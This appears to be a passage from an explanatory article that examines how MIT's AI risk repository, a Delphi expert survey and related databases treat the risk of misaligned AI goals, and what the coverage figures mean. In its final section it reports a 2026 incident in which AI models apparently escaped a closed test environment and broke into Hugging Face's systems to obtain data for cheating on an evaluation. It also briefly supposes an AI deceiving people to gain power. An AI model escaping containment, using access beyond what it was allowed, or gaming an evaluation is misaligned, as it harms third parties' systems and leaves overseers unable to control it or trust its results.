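Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lower the chance of catastrophe from misaligned goals by eight percentage points, to 9%, which implies about 17% under business as usual. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*, an interactive ranking of the risks, lists the exact mean severity.

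Misaligned goals are outside the top five by mean severity, but their chance of catastrophe is about the same as that of competitive dynamics and higher than that of false information. Their mean is no higher than that of false information, so experts must also have given them more points at the lower levels of harm. The comments fit this. One expert didn't think AI tools were advanced enough to create their own goals yet, while another thought a catastrophe would remain possible even with mitigations. According to Saeri and colleagues, misalignment is among the risks on which experts disagreed more because there are no past cases to estimate from.

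The order of the top risks is not very secure either. Mean severity differs by only 0.05 points between first and fifth place. The 95% confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe also overlap, at 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 22% for competitive dynamics.

The ranking may also understate concern about misalignment, because the definition of dangerous capabilities includes mass harm caused by misaligned systems. An expert worried about an AI deceiving people to gain power could have counted that concern under either risk.

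Document coverage is evidently a poor guide to which risks experts consider most severe. Experts gave dangerous capabilities the highest chance of catastrophe in the table, but only 26% of the documents have an entry on that risk. More documents include unfair discrimination than any other risk, but it isn't in the experts' top five.

The 17% covers any catastrophe from misaligned AI, not only one that kills a million people. A financial loss of more than $100 billion would also count, and MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but left out the financial and political outcomes that the study also counted.

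The experts may also have guessed too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 completed the survey. Forecasters in tournaments have estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but they used much stricter definitions, one of which required 800 million deaths.

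Asking only specialists about each risk could also distort the comparison. More experts claimed expertise in misaligned goals (125) than in unfair discrimination (100). But all 272 experts, whatever their expertise, could also choose up to three risks that concerned them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, at 27%. Misaligned goals were again outside the top five, so at most 22% chose them.

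The Delphi study is not independent of the repository. All five members of its core team also co-wrote the repository paper, and they used the repository's definitions. The study had a different funder, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data.

### Incidents, countermeasures and laws

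The MIT project applies its taxonomy to other collections as well, and each measures something slightly different.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's incident tracker classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. According to the Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model does the classifying, and its labels match those of human experts about as often as two experts' labels match each other. But people choose whether to report an incident, and harms that build up gradually, such as job losses, don't appear as single events.

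An incident report may describe what a system did without establishing why, which would make it hard for a classifier to tell a misaligned goal from an ordinary malfunction. A small share of incidents attributed to misaligned goals would therefore not prove that the risk is small, and a large share might reflect how journalists describe AI failures.

The mitigation database contains 2,206 proposed countermeasures from 47 documents published between 2018 and 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*. The project used a language model to help classify each countermeasure by the risk it addresses, and checked the results against human reviewers. Anyone can download the classifications and count the countermeasures for a given risk.

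This database has the same selection problem as the repository, since the team again left out documents about a single risk. It also includes some of the same documents, such as the generative AI profile by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The number of countermeasures also depends on how finely authors divide them, and it doesn't show whether anyone uses them or they work.

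For governance documents, the project uses AGORA, a dataset from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In April 2026, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reported that the project had classified more than 1,000 of these documents. Misaligned goals rank somewhere in the middle of the risks they cover. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that most of the documents come from the US federal government and that the language model tends to find too many risks in texts that use governance vocabulary.

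On an older version of that page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative took the high coverage of model safety as a sign that legislators were willing to devote attention and resources to it. It added that low coverage might only mean that a subject was new, and that the model had misapplied "governance failure", so that subdomain's place in the top five was unreliable. These cautions are sensible, and high counts need caution too, because a bill can mention a risk without providing any money to deal with it.

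### Three readings of the coverage

Some critics think talk of misaligned AI distracts from the harm AI already does. Jenny Domino, a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, and Jen Weedon, a researcher at Columbia University, write in *Who Is AI Risk For?* (2026) that imagined future catastrophes "have dominated the mainstream discourse around AI risk". They argue that people too often treat risk as a property of the AI model. This makes it look like a technical problem for the companies that build the models, and questions about people's rights and who should compensate them for harm get less attention.

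There is little sign of such crowding out in the repository's lists of risks. Unfair discrimination and loss of privacy each appear in more documents than misaligned goals do, and most of the broadest documents list misaligned goals alongside many other harms. The lists also include risks that don't come from the model itself, since the team attributed 38% of entries to human decisions and 42% to AI systems.

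But Domino and Weedon are writing about public debate in September 2026, after a series of warnings from the heads of AI companies. A framework can list every risk, but newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time, so discrimination could appear in every framework and still get little attention from them. Testing their claim would require measuring something scarce, such as news coverage, parliamentary time or research money.

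The opposite complaint is that the field neglects misaligned goals, because half of the documents leave them out. Neil Thompson, who directs FutureTech, hoped the repository would help people notice this general kind of neglect. In ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, he gave the example of everyone focusing on one risk "while overlooking others of similar importance".

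That test needs a measure of importance, which the repository doesn't have. By the Delphi study's estimates, misaligned goals are a serious risk, so someone could reasonably want more than half of the documents to mention them. But the average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and one covers only one. Documents normally leave out some risks, and they omit misaligned goals less often than most others.

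The field is more likely to be neglecting dangerous capabilities, which have a high severity rating but low coverage. Even this is uncertain, because coders may have put similar concerns under the category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which most documents mention.

The explanation that best fits the coverage pattern is that people write these lists for different purposes. Domino and Weedon also say that purposes differ, and that companies often write their lists to set priorities or comply with regulations. Different purposes would explain why documents with titles about advanced AI or extreme risks include misaligned goals much more often than those with titles about generative AI or chatbots.

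The mix of purposes affects the total. If the sample had 22 documents of the first kind and 13 of the second, instead of the reverse, and each kind included misaligned goals as often as it does now, coverage would rise from 49% to about 56%. This rise would not require any author to change their mind about the risk.

The repository's data doesn't show why there are more lists about chatbots than about advanced AI. The field may care more about chatbots, or companies and regulators may have needed lists for the products people were using.

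### Incidents since the count

Most of the documents date from 2023 or earlier. The team stopped collecting documents in December 2025, and the Delphi study's last round was in November, so neither the coverage figures nor the expert ratings can reflect the incidents with AI agents that companies disclosed in 2026.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Domino and Weedon, the models did this to get data that would let them cheat on an evaluation. Axios connected the incident to the Delphi study's findings the following week, but the experts had given their ratings at least eight months earlier.

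Future lists of AI risks will probably mention this incident, but that won't necessarily raise the coverage of misaligned goals. Cheating on an evaluation closely resembles specification gaming, which the repository files under 7.1. But Domino and Weedon point out that, according to an independent investigation, several human decisions about the test's design and configuration also contributed. An author who focuses on those decisions might describe the incident as a security failure, and the coders would then file it under a different subdomain because they follow each author's wording.
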